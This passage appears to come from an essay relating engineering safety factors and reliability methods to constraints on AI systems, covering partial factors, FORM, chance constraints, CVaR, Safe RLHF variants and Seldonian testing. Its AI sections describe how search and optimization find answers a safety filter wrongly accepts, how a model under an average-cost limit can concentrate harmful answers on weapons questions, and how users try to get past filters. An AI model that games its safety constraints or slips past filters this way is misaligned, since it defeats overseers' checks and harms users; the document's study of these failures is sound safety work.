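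Aerospace engineers disagree about how much of this a safety factor of 1.5 covers. In 1939, a senior Air Corps engineer considered reducing the factor because newer alloys bent permanently only at stresses closer to their breaking point. The reply was that the factor covered many other uncertainties, including fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of the metal, and might even help an aircraft survive shell fire. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, interprets the factor much more narrowly, reserving it for loads beyond the design limit, the bending that such loads cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. It leaves the rest to statistical tests of materials, competent analysis and quality control.

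The narrower reading is safer because, under the broader one, several groups can rely on the same margin. If the analyst, the factory and the pilot each assume that the spare 50 percent covers their own errors, their combined errors may exceed it. Even a properly built aircraft can meet a load that exceeds the margin. Zipay and colleagues list a Boeing 707 that broke up over Japan in 1966 in a gust far above its design limit.

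### Separate factors for loads and strengths

A global factor can also fail when two loads oppose each other. Suppose a roof weighs 100 units and the strongest expected wind lifts it with a force of 110. Its anchors have to hold the difference, 10, and a factor of 2 makes them strong enough for 20. If the wind is only 10 percent stronger than expected, it lifts with a force of 121, so the anchors have to hold 21 and the roof comes off.

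In 1926, the German engineer Max Mayer argued that engineers should calculate with limiting forces instead of permissible stresses, and treat loads and strengths separately. In the roof example, an engineer could multiply the uncertain wind by 1.5 and the well-known weight by 0.9. The anchors would then have to hold 165 − 90 = 75. Engineers had already seen part of the problem. According to an encyclopedia passage quoted in YourDictionary's *factor of safety*, an 1869 book by Unwin proposed that moving loads on bridges should have twice the factor of permanent ones.

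Aircraft research suggested a way to set values for the separate factors. As Ebner points out, pilots have little influence on the size of a gust, so gust loads are essentially accidental. Researchers could count how often gusts of each size occurred and estimate how often one would break a wing. In the early 1930s, German engineers proposed basing strength requirements on such statistics. Alfred Pugsley, who worked on aircraft wings in Britain, made similar proposals in 1939. He later became a professor of civil engineering and applied the approach to structures in general, in books such as *Concepts of Safety in Structural Engineering* (1951).

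In the United States, Alfred Freudenthal argued from the 1940s onward for basing safety factors on probability. He thought it absurd to refine stress calculations and then compare the results with limits derived from "still more dubious empirical numbers called safety factors" (quoted in Elishakoff). He proposed calculating the factors from the expected variation in loads and materials, and from economic considerations. In *The Analysis of Structural Safety* (1966), Freudenthal, Garretts and Shinozuka treat both load and strength as random variables and propose the probability of failure as a measure of safety.

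Most engineers found a full probability calculation too complicated for everyday design, so codes introduced from the late 1970s used *partial factors*, which increase each type of load and reduce each type of strength by a separate amount. Specialists do the probability calculations when they write the code, and designers only have to apply the factors. The specialists often use the reliability index, which is the number of standard deviations between a structure's expected state and failure.

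### Matching the old codes

Code writers also had to decide what probability of failure to aim for. They mostly took it from existing practice through *calibration*, which means estimating how reliable structures built under the old code were and choosing partial factors that gave about the same reliability.

American rules for steel buildings give a simple example. The old rules had a factor of 1.67 for a steel bar in tension. The new ones, from 1986, multiply the permanent load by 1.2 and the variable load by 1.6, and count on only 90 percent of the bar's strength. Their authors matched the two sets of rules for a variable load three times as large as the permanent one:

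(1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 3) / (1 + 3) / 0.9 = 1.67

If the two loads are equal, the same formula gives 1.56. So the new rules require less steel where more of the load is predictable, but their overall level of safety comes from the old rules. Similarly, Venter and Scotti design a single component with a traditional safety factor, calculate its probability of failure, and require their new design to be no more likely to fail.

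Calibration relies on people having lived with the old structures and found their rate of failure acceptable, which doesn't prove that the old level of safety was right. Calibration also reproduces that level only on average. Teichgräber notes that individual structures designed with partial factors can be more or less reliable than the target.

### What AI constraints lack

All these methods depend on a long record of similar structures, under loads that don't change in response to the design. When engineers lacked such a record, they used a larger factor, such as the factor of eight for the tubular bridges. A record can also become outdated. The US Air Force's B-47 bomber grew from 125,000 to more than 206,000 pounds between versions, and crews began to use it for new maneuvers such as tossing bombs in an arc. According to AFGROW, these changes markedly changed the expected loads, and the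 Air Force's program for monitoring its aircraft's structural condition began with the B-47.

AI developers change their systems much faster, and behavior can change a lot from one version to the next. In the workplace tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke rules more than three times as often as GPT-5.1, so a margin based on the older model's record would have been too small for the newer one. Developers can run far more tests than Fairbairn could, but even a million tests of one model are weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

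AI developers also have no older design code to calibrate their safety margins against. People have lived with steel buildings for more than a century, and a collapse is hard to miss. The public has not knowingly accepted the failure rate of any comparable generation of AI agents, and some constraint violations may never be detected.

Boiler makers respond to a lower safety factor by making thinner walls, much as the warehouse robot speeds up when its limit is loosened. The largest difference is in the load. A search through an AI system's possible answers can single out those where the safety check is wrong, whereas the flaws in a boiler's steel don't move to where the engineer's calculation is wrong, and gusts don't concentrate on the weakest part of a wing. In the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, nearly all the returned answers became unsafe as the system drew more candidates, although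 the filter and its errors stayed the same, so a good record with one candidate would have been no basis for setting the margin for thousands.

Ordinary users' requests to an AI system resemble traffic on a bridge, in that they vary for reasons unrelated to where a filter is weak. If the model and the amount of search it does stay fixed, a developer can count failures on these requests and set a margin much as engineers did for gusts. The count becomes unreliable when the developer retrains the model against the filter, lets it search longer, or gives it to users who are trying to get past the limit.

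## Calculating a margin from uncertainty

Structural engineers can calculate a margin by starting from the risk of failure they are willing to accept. They first describe the limit with a *limit state function*:

g = R − S

Here R is the structure's capacity and S is the load on it, so the structure fails when g is below zero. For the warehouse robot, the capacity is the true limit T, estimated at 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The load is the robot's speed x, which the engineers set through the written limit.

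The *reliability index* β, the number of standard deviations between the expected state and failure, is then

β = (100 − x)/10

and the failure probability is Φ(−β). To find a margin, the engineers work backward. A 1 percent chance of failure corresponds to an index of 2.33, which puts x at 76.7 and gives a safety factor of 1.30. A chance of one in 10,000 corresponds to an index of 3.72, a speed of 62.8 and a factor of 1.59. Making failure 100 times rarer therefore costs the robot about 14 units of speed.

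These figures are accurate only if the standard deviation is correct. If it is really 20, a robot at 76.7 has a 12 percent chance of failure. At 62.8 the chance is 3.1 percent, more than 300 times what the engineers intended.

### More than one uncertain quantity

Loads usually vary too. Suppose the robot's actual speed varies around the commanded speed x with a standard deviation of 5. If this variation is independent of the error in T, the variance of g is 10² + 5² = 125, and its standard deviation is about 11.2. The chance of failure is now 1 percent at a commanded speed of 74.0. In 1969 Allin Cornell defined the reliability index for such cases as the average of g divided by its standard deviation.

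With many uncertain quantities, the failure probability is an integral:

P = ∫ f(v) dv over all v with g(v) ≤ 0

Here v is a list of values for all the uncertain quantities, and f(v) is the probability density of that combination. The integral adds up the probability of every combination that causes failure. It rarely has an exact formula. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) puts the practical limit for direct numerical integration at about seven to ten variables, even when g is simple. Engineers can instead draw random combinations and count the failures, but estimating a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10 percent takes around a million draws.

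Cornell's index avoids the integral, because it needs only the average and standard deviation of g. Engineers estimate these by treating g as a straight line near the average values of its inputs. Unfortunately, the result then depends on how they write the limit. Take the robot at a steady speed of 76.7:

| How the engineers write g | Index | Implied chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| T − x | 2.33 | 1.0% |
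| T² − x² (comparing energies) | 2.06 | 2.0% |
| ln T − ln x (comparing ratios) | 2.65 | 0.4% |

All three formulas describe the same event, T falling below x. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* (2026) gives another example of one limit with three different indices and traces the underlying method to Freudenthal's work in the 1950s.

In 1974 Abraham Hasofer and Niels Lind removed the ambiguity by measuring the distance to the failure boundary itself. Their index is the basis of the *first-order reliability method*, or FORM, which has four steps:

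1. Rescale each uncertain quantity into a normal variable with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the robot, T = 100 + 10u₁ and the actual speed is x + 5u₂.
2. Find the point on the boundary g = 0 that is closest to the origin, where every u is zero.
3. Take its distance from the origin as β.
4. Treat the boundary as flat at that point, which gives a failure probability of Φ(−β).

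Probability density falls with distance from the origin, so the closest point on the boundary is the *most probable failure point*. For a commanded speed of 74.0, it lies at u₁ = −2.08 and u₂ = 1.04. At that point the true limit and the robot's actual speed are both 79.2, which is about 21 below the estimated limit and about 5 above the commanded speed. Uncertainty about T accounts for 80 percent of the variance of g, so the engineers would gain more from measuring T better than from buying a steadier motor.

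Vrouwenvelder lists three ways FORM can fail. The search for the closest point may never converge, it may converge on a point that is closer than its neighbors but not the closest overall, or the boundary may curve too much for a flat approximation to be accurate. Engineers will notice a search that never converges, but they can easily miss the other two problems.

The error from curvature can be very large. Suppose failure lies three standard deviations from the origin in every direction. FORM gives a failure probability of 0.13 percent, however many variables there are. The true probability is 1.1 percent with two variables and 53 percent with ten. Few structures are that badly behaved, but a system with many separate ways to fail has a milder version of the same problem, because FORM looks at only one of them. (A second-order method corrects for curvature near the closest point.)

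### Partial factors from a target index

The most probable failure point also shows how to divide a safety factor between capacity and load. For the robot, the factor on capacity is 100/79.2 = 1.26 and the factor on speed is 79.2/74.0 = 1.07. Their product is the overall factor, 100/74.0 = 1.35.

Code writers derive such partial factors for whole classes of structures. For a normally distributed strength, Vrouwenvelder gives the value that a designer should count on as

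X_d = μ(1 − αβV)

where μ is the average, V is the standard deviation divided by the average, and β is the target index. The sensitivity factor α reflects how much this quantity contributes to the risk, averaged over a representative set of structures. The partial factor is the *characteristic value* divided by X_d. For materials, the characteristic value is usually a strength that 95 percent of samples exceed.

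The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, use α = 0.8 for strengths and a target index of 3.8. If the engineers treated T this way, its characteristic value would be 83.6 and X_d would be 69.6, giving a partial factor of 1.20. Measured from the average, the total factor is 1.44, because the characteristic value already includes some margin.

In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) tested how closely designs match the target. They calculated the index for 810 design cases, using factors of 1.35 on permanent loads and 1.5 on variable ones. The weighted average was 3.74, close to the target, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities over 50 years of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000.

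They then looked for the factors that would minimize the weighted sum of squared differences from the target across all the cases. The factor on permanent loads fell to 1.19. The factors on variable loads rose to 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. These changes roughly halved the spread of the index. In *EN 1990 Eurocode*, Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee responsible for the standard, quotes three reasons for caution about such a large change: the theory is open to question, existing structures show no urgent problem, and the economic effects could be far-reaching.

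Simplified methods add errors of their own. In one example in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete*, the Eurocode's short formula for adjusting concrete factors gave a reliability index of 4.29, while a detailed simulation gave 3.57, which means a failure probability about 20 times as high. *Reliability*, guidance from the international Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), allows an approximate method to overstate the index by at most 5 percent of the target. At a target of 3.8, an error of that size makes the true failure probability roughly double the calculated one.

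### How small the probability should be

LNEC, Portugal's civil engineering laboratory, lists the current edition of the basic Eurocode, EN 1990, as the 2023 text with a March 2026 amendment. According to Formichi, its central target is a reliability index of 3.8, and each country may set its own. Over a 50-year design life, 3.8 means a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. For the previous edition, Vrouwenvelder gives targets of 3.3 for structures whose failure would do less harm and 4.3 for those whose failure would do more. The new edition adds a lower and a higher consequence class.

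The international standard ISO 2394 sets targets for a single year. They depend on the harm a failure would do and on how much it costs to make the structure safer, as Köhler (2025) shows in *Target Reliability II*:

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
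| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

JCSS's *Target Reliability*, which has the same table, gives 4.2 as the target for the most common case. This target covers only one year, so it isn't necessarily stricter than the Eurocode's 3.8, which covers a longer period. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year can add up to about 1 in 2,000 over 50 years. The total is lower if most of the risk comes from a hidden weakness, because a building that survives its first years probably doesn't have one. A target for an AI system would likewise need a period or a number of uses, because a filter that fails on one answer in 10,000 will let through about 100 bad answers in a million.

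The ISO targets come from minimizing the cost of construction plus the expected cost of failure. The robot faced the same trade-off when its score included harm. A speed of 62.8, which carries a one in 10,000 risk of crossing the true limit, would be best if crossing it were as bad as losing about 25,000 units of speed. Anyone who chooses a target index is therefore also deciding how much weight to give harm, even if they don't write it down. When lives are at stake, *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020) adds a minimum level of safety based on what society is willing to pay to save a life.

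Some of the committee's advice would transfer well to AI. It recommends higher reliability targets for parts that fail without giving people enough warning to act. If the cost of a failure would be extreme compared with the cost of construction, it recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built. But it also recommends lower targets where uncertainty is very large, because high reliability would be too expensive. An AI developer who followed that advice would accept more risk because it was very uncertain.

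### Optimizing with a failure probability as the limit

In *reliability-based design optimization*, engineers keep a design back from its limits by replacing each ordinary limit with a limit on the reliability index:

minimize cost(d) subject to β_i(d) ≥ β_target for each way of failing i

where d is the design. This creates a nested problem. An outer search compares designs, and for each design an inner search has to find the most probable failure point for every way of failing. Each step of the inner search typically evaluates g once at the current point and once more for each uncertain quantity. With ten uncertain quantities, three ways of failing and five steps per inner search, a single design takes 165 evaluations. Comparing 100 designs takes 16,500, or nearly two years if each one is an hour-long simulation.

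Agarwal and colleagues describe a method by Chen and Du that separates the two searches. Engineers solve the ordinary optimization problem, check the reliability of the result, move the limits accordingly, and repeat until the design stops changing.

Suppose the robot's true limit is known to be exactly 100, but its actual speed varies around the commanded speed with a standard deviation of one-tenth of the command. The engineers will accept a 1 percent chance of failure. The first optimization, which doesn't account for uncertainty, gives a speed of 100. At that speed the standard deviation is 10, so the check gives a margin of 23.3, and the second optimization gives 76.7. The robot's speed now varies less because it is slower, so it needs a margin of only 17.8. The third optimization gives 82.2, the fourth gives 80.9, and the process settles at 81.1.

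This takes a handful of reliability checks instead of one for every design the optimizer considers. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, the process may settle on a design that isn't the best even among similar ones. Their method uses a single search, replacing the inner search with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the equations that hold at an optimum. The resulting problem is equivalent to the nested one under certain conditions, but it adds many equations that commercial optimizers often have difficulty satisfying.

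With any of these methods, the finished design usually sits exactly at the reliability target. The robot at 81.1 has a 1 percent chance of failure and no extra margin if the engineers have underestimated how much its speed varies. Agarwal and colleagues assume that errors in the simulation models are minimal. When the errors are larger, the optimizer's curse applies to the reliability index too, and the chosen design tends to be less reliable than the model predicts.

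### How much depends on the tail

The robot's margin also depends on the assumption that the error in T follows a normal curve. Suppose it follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom instead, a common curve with heavier tails, scaled to have the same standard deviation of 10. The permitted speeds become:

| Target chance of failure | Normal curve | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
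| 1 in 100 | 76.7 | 73.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 62.8 | 25.0 |

The choice of curve hardly matters at the 1 percent target, but at a target of one in 10,000, using the heavier-tailed curve doubles the margin. If the engineers assume a normal curve and set the speed at 62.8 when the tail is actually heavier, the chance of failure is about 1 in 410, or 24 times what they intended.

The engineers would struggle to learn from data which curve is right. Suppose they could check the errors in 100 past estimates of similar limits. An average of 0.3 errors would exceed three standard deviations under the normal curve, and 1.2 under the heavier-tailed one, so finding one such error, or none, would do very little to show which curve is right. JCSS's *Annex D*, on how to interpret probabilities, warns that substantially reducing uncertainty about the type of distribution takes unrealistic amounts of data,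 and that results can be very sensitive to the type.

The committee's solution is to standardize the distributions. This makes results comparable across structures, but it doesn't make the tails of those distributions correct. The choice of probability models may affect whether a building code appears to meet its target. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen found an average index slightly below 3.8, while *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes*, which derives its own models, reports averages that generally exceed the target.

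### Can a probability replace a safety factor?

Some engineers have wanted to give up safety factors. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace the conventional concept of safety, or at least be the only rational measure of safety.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, disagree. They consider calculated probabilities useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps. In most applications, however, too much is uncertain for the calculation to give an objective probability of failure. They conclude that engineers still need safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probability. A safety factor of 2 leaves room for a mistake nobody thought of, whereas a calculated margin covers only the uncertainties included in the calculation.

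Engineers can rely on calculated probabilities without claiming that they are objective. The committee's annex treats a probability of 1 in 14,000 as a degree of belief, based on the judgment of a group of experts and updated as data come in. It doesn't treat the number as a prediction of how many buildings out of 14,000 will collapse, because the data are far too scarce. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, compare using such numbers to bookkeeping, which keeps decisions consistent with the available models and observations. The annex adds that judgment is inevitable and that a probability makes it explicit. An engineer who picks a safety factor of 2 also judges which errors are likely, but doesn't have to state that judgment.

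Köhler's 2020 paper strengthens this reply. The best design depends on how quickly the failure probability changes as the design changes, not on the probability itself. Suppose a wiring fault adds 5 percentage points to the robot's risk at every speed. An analysis that leaves out the fault will badly understate the total risk but still find the best speed, because the robot's speed doesn't affect the risk from the fault.

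This is a good reason to compare designs by their calculated probabilities, as Doorn and Hansson also accept, but not to believe the total. The engineers' own standards don't treat the total as complete. Formichi notes that the Eurocode makes no allowance for gross human errors and leaves them to quality control. Vrouwenvelder sets aside vandalism and terrorism as extremely difficult to model, because the people responsible generally aim for a load greater than the structure can bear.

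Doorn and Hansson's position fits most constraints on AI systems. People who try to get dangerous answers past a filter are like Vrouwenvelder's vandals. Even without such people, the calculation takes f(v), the probability of each combination of conditions, as given, but a longer search changes how often a system returns answers that its filter wrongly accepts. The defense of probability as a degree of belief also requires the experts' judgment to be neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on the whole. The committee relies on calibration to common practice to meet this requirement, but that calibration isn't available for AI systems.

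Some AI constraints are closer to the problems engineers usually handle, such as a robot arm's distance from a forbidden area or a fixed model's failures on ordinary requests. A calculated index can also help compare two versions of a filter under the same assumptions, even if neither version's index is a believable forecast.

A safety factor won't always work as an alternative, because it has to multiply or divide a quantity, and plain-language instructions often don't include one.

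Where there is a suitable quantity, engineers can use both methods. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) combines an allowable risk with a separate "uncertainty factor" for incomplete knowledge. *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* proposes always stating two numbers, the theoretical failure probability and a measure of how prone the structure is to gross errors. The robot's engineers could calculate a speed of 76.7 from the errors they have measured, then divide it by a factor of, say, 1.2 for whatever they have missed. The result, 63.9, is close to the speed they calculated for a risk of one in 10,000, but they don't have to claim to know the risk that precisely.

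## Constraints that must hold with a stated probability

A factory manager who doesn't know next month's demand can't promise to fill every possible order, because the necessary stock would cost too much. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, introduced a method for planning under this kind of uncertainty. A *chance constraint* requires a limit to hold with at least a stated probability:

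maximize f(x) subject to P(g(x, ξ) ≤ b) ≥ 1 − α

Here ξ stands for everything uncertain, and α is the largest acceptable probability of breaking the limit. The robot's engineers could ask for the highest speed that has at least a 99 percent chance of staying within the true limit T.

Structural engineers also use a chance constraint when they limit the probability of failure. But operations researchers also worked out what to do when nobody knows the probability distribution, as is usually the case with AI.

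### Replacing the probability with a margin

Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, describe conditions under which a limit with no random terms can replace a chance constraint. For the robot, if the error in T is normally distributed, the optimizer can replace the 1 percent chance constraint with x ≤ 100 − 2.33 · 10 = 76.7, which already includes the margin. This is the same speed that the engineers calculated from the reliability index.

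If the engineers trust only their average and standard deviation, and not the normal curve, they can use *Cantelli's inequality*. Let e = 100 − T be the amount by which they overestimated the limit. It has an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ = 10. For any t > 0, whenever e is at least kσ, (e + t)² is at least (kσ + t)². The probability of such a large error is therefore at most

E[(e + t)²] / (kσ + t)² = (σ² + t²) / (kσ + t)²

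The right side is smallest at t = σ/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). Setting this to 0.01 gives k = √99 = 9.95, so the permitted speed is 0.5.

| Accepted chance of exceeding T | Speed under a normal curve | Speed under Cantelli's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.2 | 70.0 |
| 5% | 83.6 | 56.4 |
| 1% | 76.7 | 0.5 |

A robot moving at 0.5 has practically stopped. But the average and standard deviation alone can't justify a higher speed, because at least one distribution reaches the bound. If T has a 1 percent chance of being 0.5 and is otherwise about 101, its average is 100 and its standard deviation is 10. Engineers who have reason to think this distribution is implausible know more about T than those two numbers, and they can use that knowledge to set a higher speed. For example, if they are sure that the distribution has a single peak, they can use a sharper inequality, which reduces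 the margin to about 6.6 standard deviations and raises the speed to about 34.

### Several limits, or several kinds of prompt

Suppose the robot must respect ten limits and has a 1 percent chance of breaking each one. If the errors are independent, it has a 9.6 percent chance of breaking at least one. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 1 percent. A *joint* chance constraint caps the probability of breaking at least one limit.

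The simplest way to meet a joint constraint is to divide the allowed probability of violation among the limits. If each of ten limits has a 0.1 percent chance of being violated, the chance of violating at least one is no more than 1 percent, however their errors are related. Each limit then needs a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, which lowers the robot's speed to 69.1. This is too cautious if the errors tend to occur together. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* works directly with the joint probability and shows that, under certain restrictions, an ordinary nonlinear problem can replace the chance-constrained one.

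With a chatbot, it also matters which prompts the probability covers. Suppose a developer allows harmful answers to 1 percent of all prompts, and questions about weapons make up 0.5 percent. The chatbot could answer every weapons question harmfully and use only half the allowance. If harmful answers earn the most extra reward on those questions, optimization pushes the chatbot to answer them harmfully. A separate limit for each kind of prompt prevents this, but the developer then needs enough test prompts of each kind.

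### Learning a limit from samples

Suppose the robot's true speed limit now varies from run to run, depending on the floor and the load. The engineers don't know its distribution, but they have measured it in N independent runs. In the *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi described in 2006, the engineers require the speed to be acceptable in every measured run. The fastest permitted speed is therefore the lowest limit they measured.

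A speed set at the lowest of N measured limits has more than a 1 percent chance of violating the limit on a new run only if all N measurements missed the lowest 1 percent of possible limits. The probability of that is 0.99^N, which falls below 5 percent at N = 299. So with 299 measurements, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the violation rate is at most 1 percent. If the limits follow a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the lowest of the 299 will typically be around 71 or 72. That is about 5 units slower than the robot could go if the engineers knew the curve, while a speed set using Cantelli's inequality would be about 76 units slower.

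Designs with more adjustable quantities need more samples. Campi and Simone Garatti later proved that for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, it is enough that

Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where d is the number of adjustable quantities, ε is the accepted violation rate, β is the accepted chance of being wrong about it, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i samples out of N. With ten adjustable quantities, the engineers would need about 1,570 samples instead of 299.

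The extra samples compensate for the optimizer fitting the design to the samples. It improves the design until particular samples block any further gain, and each additional adjustable quantity lets it push the design to the limit on one more sample. A design with 30 adjustable quantities can satisfy all 299 samples and still violate the limit in 10 percent of new cases on average. The observed violation rate of zero is much too optimistic because the optimizer chose the design using those same samples.

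A language model has billions of adjustable weights, and training it isn't a convex problem, so this formula is no help. Developers need another way to avoid fitting a model to the examples they use to check it.

### How bad the violations are

A chance constraint limits the probability that a system breaks a limit, but not how far the system exceeds it. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares this approach with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the cost of correcting violations afterward, and calls chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique."

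*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, takes the size of a violation into account. It is the average cost in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent. For the robot, the cost could be x − T, the amount by which its speed x exceeds the true limit T. Requiring this cost to average zero or less in the worst 1 percent of cases limits the speed to 73.3 under the normal curve, compared with 76.7 for the chance constraint. At 73.3, the robot has about a 0.4 percent chance of exceeding T.

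CVaR also responds more strongly to a heavy tail. If the error follows the heavier-tailed curve from the previous section, the speed falls from 76.7 to 73.9 under the 1 percent chance constraint and from 73.3 to 65.5 under the CVaR limit.

CVaR is hard to estimate because it depends on rare events. In 1,000 samples, the worst 1 percent is ten cases, and one extreme case can dominate their average. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that both chance constraints and CVaR depend on credible probability estimates. Setting several chance constraints is a simpler way to account for severity. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) limits the probability that the harm from an answer exceeds a chosen threshold, and suggests ranking different kinds of harm by importance. For example, a developer might accept minor factual slips in 5 percent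 of answers but dangerous instructions in only one in 100,000.

### Why AI training often limits the average

Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits neither a probability nor a tail. Like Safe RLHF, it keeps the average cost within a budget d by adjusting a multiplier λ on the cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (estimated average cost − d))

where η is a small step size. If training settles down, λ ends up as the shadow price of the budget.

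For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues alternated between updating the model and updating the multiplier λ, and estimated the current cost with a moving average over recent outputs. λ therefore responds to slightly outdated costs, which can make the model swing back and forth across the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes updates that dampen these swings. Dampening them matters because the developer deploys the last version of the model, which may exceed the limit even if the versions produced during training met it on average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds its threshold.

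A limit on average cost still allows rare, severe violations, as Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* with a two-valued example. If 1 percent of answers have a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of zero, the average is only 1. When costs can't be negative, limiting the average does restrict the worst cases a little. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the fact that the average cost of the worst fraction ε of answers can't exceed the overall average divided by ε. With an average limit of 1, the worst 1 percent of answers can still average as much as 100.

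Safe RLHF lacks even this protection, because it assigns negative costs to harmless answers. Ninety-nine answers at −1 offset one at +99, and ninety-nine at −10 offset one at +990. Making harmless answers score as even more harmless helps nobody, but it lets the model give a worse answer and still meet the constraint.

The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also limits the average cost. It draws several complete answers and picks the one with the highest r − λc, where r is the reward score and c is the cost score. A larger λ always lowers the average cost of the theoretically best policy, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the right value. The right value was 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Smaller values broke the cost limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

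The calibrated system is right at its limit, so a somewhat riskier set of prompts would make it exceed that limit. The paper suggests adding a margin by repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and using one of the higher values of λ, but doesn't analyze how well this works.

The learned cost may also be a poor measure of harm. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the answers hardly changed whether λ was zero, 0.6 or higher. The paper's explanation is that the judge mixes up helpfulness and harmlessness, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That is plausible, but the ratings would also hardly change if lowering the learned cost had little effect on actual harm.

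### Limiting the tail of a chatbot's costs

Some newer training methods constrain more than the average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. The method sorts both sets of costs from lowest to highest, measures the improvement at each point, and requires the weighted total of these improvements to reach a set level. Equal weights constrain the average cost, while putting all the weight on the highest costs constrains CVaR.

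In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, 97 percent of the CVaR version's answers were safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version's costs were lower in the tail but higher on average, and its answers were less helpful. Training and this evaluation used the same learned cost model. On a separate set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the CVaR version won 28.6 percent of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 24.9 percent, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The constraint also adds up improvements without subtracting the places where costs got worse, so its guarantee of a lower tail risk holds in full only if costs got worse nowhere.

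Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to protect a model's safety training while a developer fine-tunes the model for a new task. For each of 5,000 safety examples, they compare the probability of a known safe answer before and after fine-tuning. The safe answer may become more than about 10 percent less likely in at most 5 percent of the examples.

A yes-or-no count of violations has no slope for training to follow, so the method replaces it with a ramp. With the chosen settings, an example starts to count as soon as its safe answer becomes less likely, counts as one violation at the threshold, and keeps rising after that. An example at five times the threshold counts as five violations. The ramp is never below the true count, so keeping the ramp within the limit guarantees that the count is within it too. The ramp also penalizes severe failures more heavily, much as CVaR does.

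In one experiment, half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on a sentiment task, Qwen-3.5-4B responded harmfully to 54.6 percent of 700 new harmful prompts, according to a classifier. Fine-tuning with the chance constraint reduced this rate to 34.0 percent, while task accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 95.7 percent. The method's advantage over other defenses was less consistent. On the larger Qwen-3.5-9B, its harmful response rate was 53.9 percent, slightly higher than the rates of two competing methods.

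Even a perfectly enforced constraint of this kind would only keep the model close to its original behavior. That is a weak standard, because the 4B model responded harmfully to 35.0 percent of the prompts before fine-tuning.

### Choosing on one set of data and testing on another

Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a chatbot, wants a harmful-answer rate of at most 1 percent, and tests every version on the same 500 prompts. Every version's true rate is 2 percent. Each has a 6.5 percent chance of giving five or fewer harmful answers and appearing to meet the limit. If the versions fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes is 97 percent. A version that passes has only a 6.5 percent chance of passing again on 500 fresh prompts.

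The *Seldonian* approach, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, builds a fresh test into the training procedure. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, stated its requirement as

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a(D) is the model that procedure a produces from it, and g is above zero if the model's behavior is unacceptable. The probability refers to the data, not to individual answers. With δ = 0.05, if many developers used the procedure on different random data, at most 5 percent would get an unacceptable model.

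A simple version works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose the best candidate that seems likely to pass a safety test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise, return "no solution found."

The optimizer didn't use the second part to choose the candidate, so it can't have fitted the candidate to that part's errors. The guarantee therefore holds however the procedure chooses the candidate in step 2.

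However, a carelessly chosen candidate will often fail the test. Suppose individual costs have a standard deviation of 10, the average must not exceed zero, and each part has 1,000 examples. At 95 percent confidence, the test requires a measured average of −0.52 or lower. If step 2 uses the same threshold, the optimizer will choose a candidate at −0.52, which will fail the test about half the time.

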